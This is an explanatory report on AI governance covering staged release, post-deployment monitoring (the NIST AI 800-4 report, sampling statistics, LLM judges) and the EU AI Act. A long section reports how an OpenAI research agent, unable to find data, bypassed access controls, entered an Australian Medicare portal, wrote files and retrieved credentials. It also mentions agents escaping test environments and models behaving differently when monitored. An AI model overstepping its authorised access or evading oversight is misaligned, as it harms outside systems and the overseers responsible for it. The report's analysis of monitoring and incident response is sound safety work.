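A named person needs the authority to decide whether to launch. Turley oversaw the April update, but Georgetown Law was still asking in July who had authorised its release. It would be sensible to choose someone whose targets don't depend on usage, and to require a written reason for launching over an expert's objection. OpenAI's question instead put the burden on the testers to justify a delay.

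Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from faults that the review misses. OpenAI extended the GPT-4o update from a small trial to all its users in about two days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so an intermediate stage of 1% would have reached 5 million people. If a serious fault affects one user in 100,000 each week, a trial with 10,000 users will probably miss it, while 5 million users will produce about 50 cases a week. Somebody has to monitor for those cases before the next stage begins. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-6 Astra, starting with selected organisations and planning to add paying users over the following days, according to its announcement. A few days may be too short to reveal problems that develop over long relationships with a chatbot.

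A rollback plan should specify a version that has passed the same criteria as the new one, or it may repeat OpenAI's experience with GG. It should also cover people who used the faulty version, because a rollback doesn't correct advice ChatGPT has already given, such as encouragement to stop taking medication. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed users who received such advice.

These arrangements also matter to deployers because a developer's update can change a system they have already tested. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so a company whose staff relied on ChatGPT would not have known to repeat its local validation. The company could have caught the change by running a fixed set of questions every week, including a few that proposed bad ideas.

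## What monitoring after launch involves: the NIST report of March 2026

*Post-deployment monitoring* is any measurement of how an AI system behaves once it is in at least partial working use. A company that asks its chatbot the same questions every week to see whether the answers have changed is doing a simple form of it. In March 2026 Rao and colleagues published NIST AI 800-4, which catalogues the problems that make such monitoring difficult and records experts' views. It prescribes no method, so a company has to work out for itself how many answers to check and how many errors should trigger an alarm.

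### Where NIST's list of problems came from

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 people through the NIST AI Consortium. (Rao and colleagues put total attendance at more than 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers by kind of monitoring and kind of problem.

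Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and chat logs. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role. The list therefore shows what informed people worry about, but not how many organisations have each problem. The papers all date from June 2025 or earlier.

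Compared with the papers, the participants spoke more about how people interact with AI systems and less about security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected these interactions. That is plausible, although a different search might have found a different mix of papers.

### Six things to monitor

*Functionality monitoring* checks whether the system continues to work as intended. For the home insurer's claims assistant, the obvious signal is the share of sampled answers that an experienced claims handler judges wrong. The main difficulty is getting *ground truth*, a reliable record of the right answers to compare with. In live use, this record often arrives late, costs too much or doesn't exist. The insurer might not learn that the assistant gave a wrong deadline until months later, when the insurer refuses a claim. Participants also asked how to set a baseline,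 and how far performance may fall below it before someone has to act.

*Operational monitoring* checks whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure. Response times and downtime are easy to measure, and engineers have measured them in ordinary software for decades, but the records are scattered. A slow answer may have passed through the insurer's website, a document search, a filter and the developer's model, each with its own log. Computing bills also leave out the staff time spent keeping the system running.

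*Human factors monitoring* checks whether the system is transparent to its users and gives them good results. The insurer could count how many customers telephone within a day of using the assistant. But usage data show little about what people wanted or thought. A customer who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. Pop-up surveys don't solve this. One participant warned that most people ignore them and those who answer are unhappy. The insurer also may not know who its users are, which matters because a wrong answer can do more damage to a confused 85-year-old than to a solicitor.

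*Security monitoring* checks whether the system is safe from attack and misuse. The insurer could count attempts to make the assistant reveal another customer's claim, and the share that succeed. Rao and colleagues single out deception as the difficulty, since a model might behave well when it detects that someone is monitoring it. A simple claims assistant is unlikely to do this, but the insurer's count would still omit any attack that nobody noticed. NIST also concludes from its proof about the limits of guardrails that security monitoring has no end date.

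*Compliance monitoring* checks whether the system follows the relevant laws, standards and policies. Under the EU AI Act, monitoring is itself a legal duty for some systems. One possible signal of compliance is the share of sampled conversations in which the assistant gave a legally required notice. Participants seemed more troubled by what to measure than by how to measure it, because the rules keep changing and differ between countries. They also said that many organisations don't check whether users are breaking the terms of service, even for abuses as serious as generating sexual images of children.

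*Large-scale impacts monitoring* checks whether the system promotes "human flourishing", a phrase that also appears in the White House's AI Action Plan. For its claims assistant, the insurer could check something narrower, such as whether older customers have abandoned more claims since the launch. The main problem with this kind of monitoring is defining a measure at all. Incident reports don't help much, because a harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case. If a vague answer leads one customer in fifty to drop a valid $40 claim, nobody is likely to complain. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy. Often no single organisation can then observe the effects, and the developer can't recall the model.

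### Drift that software can and cannot detect

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Many tools can detect drift, but they detect different kinds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers, vendors' websites and other sources on monitoring. It distinguishes *feature drift*, a change in a system's inputs; *prediction drift*, a change in its outputs; and *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between the inputs and the right answers.

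After a storm, the insurer's customers suddenly ask about fallen trees. A detector that compares this week's questions with last month's will report feature drift, even if every answer is correct. Questions about frozen pipes will trigger it each January unless someone sets it to compare January with the previous January.

The insurer's outdated water-damage deadline was the opposite case, because the questions and answers stayed the same while the policy changed. This is concept drift, and comparing old and new text cannot reveal it, so someone has to compare the answers with the current policy. Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift was among the most commonly monitored properties, but only two of the 94 sources covered concept drift by name. More measured accuracy, which would also expose an outdated answer, but only if the organisation has up-to-date ground truth.

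### Obstacles to every kind of monitoring

NIST's participants said they lacked trusted methods and had no agreement on what to measure, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Most have not been assessed. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a tool or method, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and nine had tested monitoring in live production. Researchers' own methods have been tested more than these totals suggest, because the review includes 39 tool websites, and sales pages rarely contain experiments. However, an insurer choosing a monitoring tool will read those sales pages rather than the research.

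Another obstacle is poor visibility between developer and deployer. After a faulty model update, the insurer that deployed the model sees the errors, while the developer knows what changed. But developers have promised many business customers that they will keep their data private, which can prevent the two from combining this information.

AI products also change fast. Participants described vendors adding features before customers could check that their monitoring covered the new features. Human review is hard to expand quickly enough, because a company's user numbers can double in a week and training enough reviewers to match takes longer.

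Incentives are often weak or perverse. According to one participant, customers have to want monitoring enough to pay for it as an extra feature, and companies have little reason to report their own incidents. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become uninformative once people are under pressure to improve it. If the insurer pays its claims team a bonus for a low measured error rate, reviewers may approve doubtful answers. Others mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is likely to be. The insurer's dashboard may track response time to the millisecond but contain nothing about deadlines.

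The last shared obstacle is a shortage of money and qualified staff. One participant thought that organisations without enough AI experts risked "blind spots and overconfidence". Naveed and colleagues' figures suggest that new tools have done little about this. The researchers counted nine sources that reported drift as a problem and 18 that offered something to address it. For gaps in skills and organisation, including unclear ownership, the counts were 30 and ten. These counts are rough, because a vendor has little reason to advertise a problem it can't solve, but toolmakers do seem to have concentrated on what software can fix.

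### A monitoring plan for the insurer

The following plan is an illustration and does not come from NIST, but each step is meant to address a difficulty that Rao and colleagues or Naveed and colleagues report.

1. **Baseline.** The insurer takes the error rate from its local validation and confirms it on a few weeks of live answers. It writes down what counts as an error, so that a wrong deadline counts and a clumsy sentence doesn't.
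2. **Signals.** The main signal is the number of errors in a sample of answers. The insurer also tracks follow-up calls and complaints that mention the assistant, and makes sure that the complaints reach the assistant's owner.
3. **Sampling.** Software picks the answers at random. If reviewers picked them, they would tend to choose odd-looking ones, and fluent wrong answers would escape.
4. **Threshold.** The insurer decides in advance how many errors in a day will raise an alarm, and works out how often that number will occur by chance.
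5. **Owner.** The head of claims receives the alarm, and a named deputy covers weekends and holidays.
6. **Action.** The person on duty first checks whether the errors are real and have a common cause. The plan lists what that person may do without asking, such as removing a topic from the assistant or switching it off, and who must hear about it.
7. **Record.** The insurer keeps the sample, the grades and the decision, along with the versions of the model, instructions and policy documents in use that day.

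The versions in the last step are easy to forget. Working out which part of a system caused a fault was the most frequently reported problem in Naveed and colleagues' review, mentioned by 31 sources. If the insurer knows that its documents changed on Tuesday and the model didn't, it can skip most of the investigation.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day and 0.5% of them, or 50, are wrong. The error rate then rises to 1.5%, or 150 a day. Claims handlers grade 300 randomly chosen answers a day and raise an alarm if they find five or more errors.

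On a normal day they should expect 300 × 0.005 = 1.5 errors, and after the change 300 × 0.015 = 4.5. The actual number varies by luck. When errors are rare and independent, the *Poisson approximation* gives the chance of finding at least *k* of them when the expected number is λ:

P(at least k errors) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

With λ = 1.5 and k = 5, the sum in brackets is 4.398 and e^(−1.5) is 0.223, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.981, or about 1.9% a day. That is about one false alarm every eight weeks. With λ = 4.5, the chance of an alarm is about 47% a day, so the alarm takes 1/0.47, or about two days, on average. By then the assistant has given roughly 200 more wrong answers than usual.

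If the insurer can spare staff for only 60 checks a day, it has to lower the alarm threshold as well.

| Checks a day | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm, per day | Chance of detecting the change, per day | Average days to detect it | Extra wrong answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 1.9% | 47% | 2.1 | About 210 |
| 60 | 2 | 3.7% | 23% | 4.4 | About 440 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.4% | 6% | 16 | About 1,600 |

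The insurer cannot make up for the missing reviewers by changing the alarm threshold. With 60 checks and an alarm at two errors, it gets twice as many false alarms and takes more than twice as long to notice a real problem. Raising the threshold to three errors nearly eliminates the false alarms, but leaves customers with wrong answers for over two weeks.

If each check takes two minutes, 300 checks take ten hours a day, more than one full-time job, and 60 take two hours. Cutting those eight hours looks like an easy saving because the harm appears only when something goes wrong. Whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how serious the additional 230 or so errors are, for example whether they are wrong telephone numbers or wrong deadlines.

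The insurer also needs someone to respond to the alarm. If it goes off on Friday evening and nobody sees it until Monday evening, the assistant gives another 300 extra wrong answers, more than it gave while the reviewers were still looking for the problem.

The chance of detecting a change depends almost entirely on the number of answers people check, rather than the share, so small deployers have to check a larger share of theirs. An insurer with 1,000 answers a day would need roughly the same 300 checks to detect the same change as quickly, which means grading nearly a third of everything its assistant writes. It would have fewer wrong answers, but its reviewers would cost as much.

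Few organisations seem to do this kind of calculation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that monitoring of clinical AI should come with explicit guarantees on the rates of false alarms and missed problems. It describes current practice as often manual and sporadic, and cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

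### Letting another model do the checking

Workshop participants also asked how human review should fit with *LLM-as-a-judge*, the practice of having a second language model grade the answers. Because a judge can grade all 10,000 answers, even a mediocre one can detect a rise in errors better than careful people who read 3% of them. If a judge catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones, it flags about 538 answers on a normal day, only 40 of which are wrong. After the error rate triples, it flags about 613. That difference is more than three times the usual day-to-day variation, so an alarm with the same 1.9% false-alarm rate would detect the change on the first day nearly nine times out of ten.

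But this works only while the judge stays the same. If its developer updates it and it starts flagging 5.75% of correct answers instead of 5%, it will also flag about 612 answers, even though the assistant hasn't changed. And if the judge uses the same outdated policy documents as the assistant, it will approve every wrong deadline.

Judges in live use can be far worse than this. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a telecoms system that turns questions into database queries. The system's judge scored 0.04 out of 1 for agreement with human graders, barely better than chance. Rewriting the judge's instructions raised this to 0.37 at best, while a different model reached 0.72. This was a single deployment and the paper's authors did the human grading themselves, so the figures may not carry over to other companies.

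Several proposals from statisticians have an LLM judge grade everything while people grade a random sample. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats the human grades as the quantity to estimate and the judge's grades as inexpensive supporting information, and shows how to calculate how many of each are needed. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), the researchers deliberately gave their judges a bias, made them repeat one another's mistakes, and made them all fail on the same 8% of cases. The estimates stayed valid each time because their validity rested on the random human checks, and the bad judges only made the method less efficient.

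The random sample must include answers that the judge passed. Staff who check only flagged answers will find the judge's false alarms but never the bad answers it missed, which are the ones that reach customers.

Using a judge doesn't always save work, either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares having people grade answers directly with having them measure a judge's error rates, and finds that which is cheaper depends on how good the judge is and what each kind of review costs. To measure the judge's 5% false-flag rate to within 0.75 of a percentage point, the insurer would need people to grade about 3,200 correct answers, which would take up the claims handlers' 300 daily checks for 11 days. A simple precaution is to have the judge regrade the same few hundred old answers every week. Because the answers stay the same, a clear shift in the grades means that the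 judge has changed.

Naveed and colleagues found a similar division of labour across the tools they reviewed. Software mostly handles detection and alerts, while people choose the measures and investigate the causes. This split seems sensible for now, provided the company doesn't treat the automated part as all the monitoring it needs.

### How often to monitor, and who should do it

One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" How often to check depends on how fast the harm occurs and how long the evidence takes to appear. The insurer has to block an answer containing another customer's bank details before anyone reads it. For wrong answers, daily sampling is reasonable. It will take months to tell whether older customers are abandoning claims, so daily checks would mostly produce noise.

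Participants also wondered whether monitoring should follow a schedule or respond to particular events. The insurer needs both. Suppose the extra 100 errors a day are all wrong deadlines for water damage. The random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, which may or may not be enough for the insurer to notice. If somebody had asked the assistant about water damage on the day the policy changed, one question could have exposed the problem. But a check like this finds only the faults that someone thought to look for, such as those that follow a known change. The insurer needs the random sample to find other faults, including those caused by updates that the developer doesn't announce.

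Rao and colleagues list who should monitor, and who should fix what the monitoring finds, as open questions. Dividing the work by what each side can see settles part of this. Only the insurer can compare answers with its own policies and claims. The developer can test the model itself, and is better placed to recognise a new kind of attack that has appeared at several customers. A contract can require the developer to announce updates and the insurer to report faults, and can name someone on each side to receive the messages.

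Outsiders could also check both companies' work, but participants said that third-party evaluations are often one-off. They were also wary of leaving the checking to users. For example, a customer dealing with a burst pipe shouldn't have to verify the assistant's answers.

### Connecting what different organisations know

Suppose ten small insurers have built assistants on the same model, each checks 60 answers a day, and an update by the developer triples the error rate at all of them. Each insurer alone has a 23% chance per day of raising the alarm. If they pooled their 600 checks and set the alarm at seven errors, the chance would rise to 79%, with slightly fewer false alarms than each has now. Pooling would help with any fault that comes from the developer, but not with the water-damage deadline, which was one insurer's own mistake.

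This kind of sharing is rare. Rao and colleagues found no central body that collects reports of serious flaws, and each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria. News coverage heavily influences which incidents the databases include. Participants weren't sure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security hole. Companies also worry about legal exposure and revealing trade secrets.

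Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that governments should link three kinds of information. Companies that host models know how much each industry uses them. Application developers know what people use them for. Information about harm comes from incident reports, surveys of the people affected and economic statistics. If a regulator knew that many companies used the same few models to screen job applications, for example, it could see that one model's bias could shut the same people out of many jobs.

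Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by monitoring public reports of harm and asking companies for a few figures, such as usage by industry and region or minutes of downtime a month. Companies could supply these voluntarily, but then the most cooperative ones would be overrepresented. Governments could instead compel companies to report, as the UK's statistics office can already do with its business surveys. The EU AI Act also requires some reporting after release.

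The main evidence for the proposal comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration combines individual doctors' observations with data on whole populations, and can add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. Accident investigation boards have sharply reduced transport deaths, although only in high-income countries. These examples make the proposal reasonable. However, a drug stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model overnight. A regulator that receives quarterly figures might learn about a faulty update long after the developer has replaced it. Quarterly figures would be more useful for slow problems, such as an industry's growing dependence on one supplier.

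Stein and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties. People type private matters into chatbots, so governments would need either consent or methods that analyse use without exposing individuals. Criminals could learn from detailed incident reports which methods work, and competitors could use usage figures to find gaps in the market. Industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality. When anyone can run an open-weight model on their own hardware, there may be no company to ask for data on how it is used.

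The agreement between this proposal and NIST's findings is less impressive than it looks, because Stein reviewed a draft of the NIST report and co-wrote two of the five papers from which NIST began its literature search. Still, the workshop participants, many of whom work with these systems, raised the lack of sharing themselves. In its November 2026 notice on incident management, NIST still listed evidence collection and sharing incident information as areas for future work.

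## An OpenAI agent in an Australian government system: noticing, reporting and responding

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using for internal research got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. Nobody at OpenAI noticed for weeks, and the government apparently didn't notice at all. OpenAI found the event in its records in August and told the affected agency in September. Two weeks later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it publicly. The direct harm seems to have been small, but the case is unusually well documented because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

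### Who knew what, and when

The website is the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, where anyone can look up figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to use published statistics to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), quoted at length in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), says that the model had difficulty finding the figures and, still trying to answer the question, took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

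Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from the released messages. The table below gives Australian dates and times.

| Date | OpenAI | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then gets into the Medicare portal | No sign that anyone notices |
| July | OpenAI starts reviewing old training and test runs after its agents break into Hugging Face, an AI platform | |
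| By 12 August | The security team documents the Medicare incident internally | |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public | Nobody notices the email that day |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | | The team starts testing whether the reported flaw is real, and its head alerts other technology executives |
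| 15 September | | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have now heard |
| 22 September | | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Sam Altman, the chief executive, speaks to Albanese | Albanese makes the incident public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes its account and an apology | |

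The 22 September date comes from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had also met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the incident.

Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) and other reports count from 18 June, a US date, to 10 September, an Australian date. In either country's time, the gap was about 83 days.

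The released messages come from the Australian side. They give the minute a security team opened an email in Canberra's system, but they can't show who at OpenAI first saw the incident or who approved the email. For those weeks, outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's statements.

### What the two sides agree on

Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal files from a portal whose contents Albanese described as non-sensitive.

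OpenAI reported in an email on 10 September that the model had created a small test file and read it back. Even so, the government and OpenAI seemed to disagree for a few days about whether the agent had also written files to the server. Albanese said on 24 September that Services Australia believed it had, and Novaknown pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. The account of 28 September publicly confirmed that the model wrote files.

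A discrepancy about credentials, such as passwords and access keys, matters more. According to the email, OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed any. Eighteen days later, OpenAI's public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia needed to know this early, because anyone who holds a working password may be able to get back in.

The two sides still describe the seriousness of the incident differently. Albanese told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". Marles took a position in between. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that he called the delay utterly unacceptable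 but the impact "relatively minor", and said the system was not compromised in any way. He said this four days before OpenAI's statement about credentials.

Marles was probably right about the impact, but the harm was small mainly because this portal held little worth protecting. The same behaviour could have done far more harm in a database of patient records, although such a database would presumably have had stronger security.

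### Why OpenAI waited

Albanese objected to the delay and to how OpenAI gave notice, saying the company took "way too long" and then wrote to "just the public mailbox" (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

OpenAI explained that it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

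OpenAI knew for 29 days that its agent had got in, while the agency that could fix the weakness was unaware. During that time, somebody with worse intentions could have found the weakness the agent had used. Investigating first has some merit, because a vague warning is hard to act on and a false one wastes a security team's time. But the wait didn't even produce a full account, since the email was wrong about the credentials.

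The complaint about the mailbox is weaker than the complaint about the delay, because the address exists for security tip-offs. An outside researcher who had spotted a flaw in the portal would reasonably have used that address, but OpenAI's own system had exploited the flaw. OpenAI still wrote about a "security vulnerability" in its email, and Services Australia handled it as one, spending the first days checking that the flaw was real. A message that opened by saying an OpenAI system had broken into the agency's server might have reached senior people faster. Kwon accepted that OpenAI should use channels that reach several parts of a government.

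### Where the 83 days went

To deal with an incident like this, the organisation has to detect the event, recognise it as an incident, find out whom it affected and decide to tell them. Whoever receives the message then has to pass it to people who can act on it.

| Step | Time taken | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | Up to 54 days, together with recognising it | Slow |
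| Recognising it as an incident | Within the same 54 days | Unclear |
| Finding the affected party | Within the next 29 days | Unclear, but probably quick |
| Deciding to tell them | Most of the same 29 days | Slow, as OpenAI admits |
| Passing the message on | 9 days to reach the prime minister's office | Slow for an emergency |

Detection took the longest. The break-in happened late on a Thursday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so the hour doesn't explain why nobody intervened. OpenAI went looking only because of the Hugging Face break-in a month later. Services Australia did no better at detecting the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

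*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation republished by The Straits Times, reports that two employees told top executives months before the incidents that they were worried OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. OpenAI had also overruled the expert testers of GPT-4o a year earlier.

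The time taken for **recognition** is harder to judge. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, so finding the Medicare case within weeks of starting was reasonably fast. Nobody outside the company knows how long the case then waited in a queue before a person classed it as an incident.

How an organisation defines an incident also matters. Before the agent reached the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body. OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted by Smalley and Greig, that the agent's activity there did not meet the threshold for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". Yet OpenAI also reported unsuccessful attempts to bypass the institute's access controls. Security teams usually want to know about failed attempts, and this one was also the best early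 warning available. An alert when the agent first tried to get round a block might have led someone to stop it before it moved on to Medicare.

**Finding the affected party** should have been easy, because the portal belongs to a named government agency. OpenAI has not published how long it took. A lack of contacts seems an unlikely reason for using the public mailbox, because Altman met Marles the same month.

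OpenAI decided to tell Services Australia about the incident at least 29 days after documenting it. The company has explained the delay in general terms, but not how much of that time it spent on investigation, legal review or waiting for approval to send an email.

Passing the message on took days at each stage. Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked the tip-off mailbox only once a day. The email waited almost 36 hours, and then a weekend followed. By 14 September the agency was already working on a fix, which was the most urgent task, but it did not ask OpenAI for details until twelve days after OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before they were ready.

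News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and the Australian side was responsible for nine of those days. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the break-in on the day it happened, those nine days would have been almost the whole delay. Faster detection and reporting by the developer would therefore help much less if its warning still went to a mailbox that nobody reads until the following afternoon.

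Both problems are fairly easy to remedy. Organisations that run agents can prepare a template for a short first notice that states which system the agent reached and when, what is known, what is still uncertain, whom to call, and when the next update will come. OpenAI could probably have filled in most of this by 12 August. Organisations that receive these notices can send any report of an actual intrusion straight to the person on duty, who then telephones the sender.

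### Internal research use is also deployment

The model was experimental and ran without the full set of safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI never intended to release it, so a launch review like the one that failed to stop the GPT-4o update would not have covered it. But the agent was working on the live internet, and the consequences fell on an agency that had not agreed to take part in the research.

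The server was real, even though the task was for training and evaluation and nobody at OpenAI needed to know about skin medicines in Victoria. For managing risk, a system is deployed once it can affect people or computers outside the organisation that runs it. From then on it needs an owner, access limits, monitoring and a plan for when it goes wrong, whether or not it has any customers.

The organisation can approve the environment in which the runs take place, so researchers don't need approval for each of several billion runs. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models saved copies of web pages instead. An agent that can reach only a saved copy of the Medicare portal can't break into the real one, provided the block holds. OpenAI's models have escaped from test environments before, so someone still has to monitor it.

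Companies that buy agents can make the same mistake with a pilot. If the home insurer lets a few employees try out an agent that can log in to a repair firm's booking system, it has deployed the agent, even if it calls the project a trial. In Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security argues that if a leading AI lab couldn't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either, unless they monitor what their agents do while the agents are running.

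### What OpenAI disclosed and changed

OpenAI began publishing more of its incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company disclosed six on 16 September and introduced a new internal process for staff to report safety problems. OpenAI had not made the Medicare incident public before Albanese did. Later disclosures covered incidents involving US government websites, including a failed attempt to breach the Department of Education's site. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" and had again taken months to discover and disclose them.

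OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations, so the published cases are only part of the total. Some cases may involve several organisations, and some organisations may not appear in any published case. The count is also rising partly because OpenAI is now searching so extensively. Its review goes back to November 2025, and the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data.

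OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity in Australia and paged staff for urgent review. It also says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 finding gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

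Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed in October that companies treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (as The Next Web reported that month). In June, the ability to stop the agent would not have protected the Medicare portal on its own, because nobody knew there was anything to stop, but it could have done so combined with a working alert. The break-in seems to have taken about an hour, which is too little time to find out who is allowed to interrupt an expensive training run.

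The control also has to work without the model's cooperation. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security firm Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that a system under containment should not be responsible for containing itself. Nahum recommends strong isolation and independent enforcement. Security firms have an interest in giving this advice, but it fits this case well.

### New rules in Australia and an inquiry in Europe

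Albanese set up a taskforce to review the incident and the government's ability to respond to similar ones, and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome this requirement. Anthropic's own agents have broken into other organisations' systems, but it has found no incidents involving Australian government systems. It said it would have notified the government of one "within a matter of days or sooner".

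A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the clock starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, as it does under the EU AI Act, a three-day limit would have cut the 29 days to three but left the preceding 54 days unchanged. It could even favour companies that don't look for incidents, since they have nothing to report. To shorten the earlier period, a law would also have to require developers to log and monitor what their agents do on other people's systems, including agents that the public never sees.

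The European Commission may soon have to decide how far its existing powers extend to such agents. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, after both companies disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the EU law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a developer whose released product broke into a government website, but perhaps not if the developer's agent did so during a training run.

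## The EU AI Act: organisational duties written into law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns several practices that the NIST framework only recommends into legal duties, such as monitoring a system after launch and giving somebody the authority to stop it. Most of these duties concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later through an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

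The Act covers deployers based in the EU, and developers and deployers elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU. An American company that uses AI to score job applicants for a French employer therefore has to comply.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The product rule covers AI that serves as a safety component of a product such as a medical device, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

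The other rule is a list of uses, Annex III. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the list includes employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. A developer may exempt a system in one of these areas if it decides the system poses no significant risk, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and these probably include most software that scores job applicants.

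The home insurer's claims assistant is probably not high-risk, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not answering questions about home insurance claims. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o have separate rules. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

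The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", meaning temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A training run on the live internet, like the one in which OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, doesn't clearly fit either description.

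### Training staff and managing quality

The *AI literacy* duty in Article 4 is the broadest, because it applies to developers and deployers of any AI system. From February 2025 they had to ensure, as best they could, that staff working with AI had "a sufficient level" of knowledge. The Omnibus reduced this to taking measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and added that nobody has to guarantee any particular level.

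The European Parliament and Council say they loosened the AI literacy duty because a strict one did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small companies most. They add that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires. That seems optimistic, given the gaps in knowledge and training that McKinsey's survey found. The furniture retailer might have had to defend its single hour of training per employee under the old wording, but doing so would be much easier under the new one.

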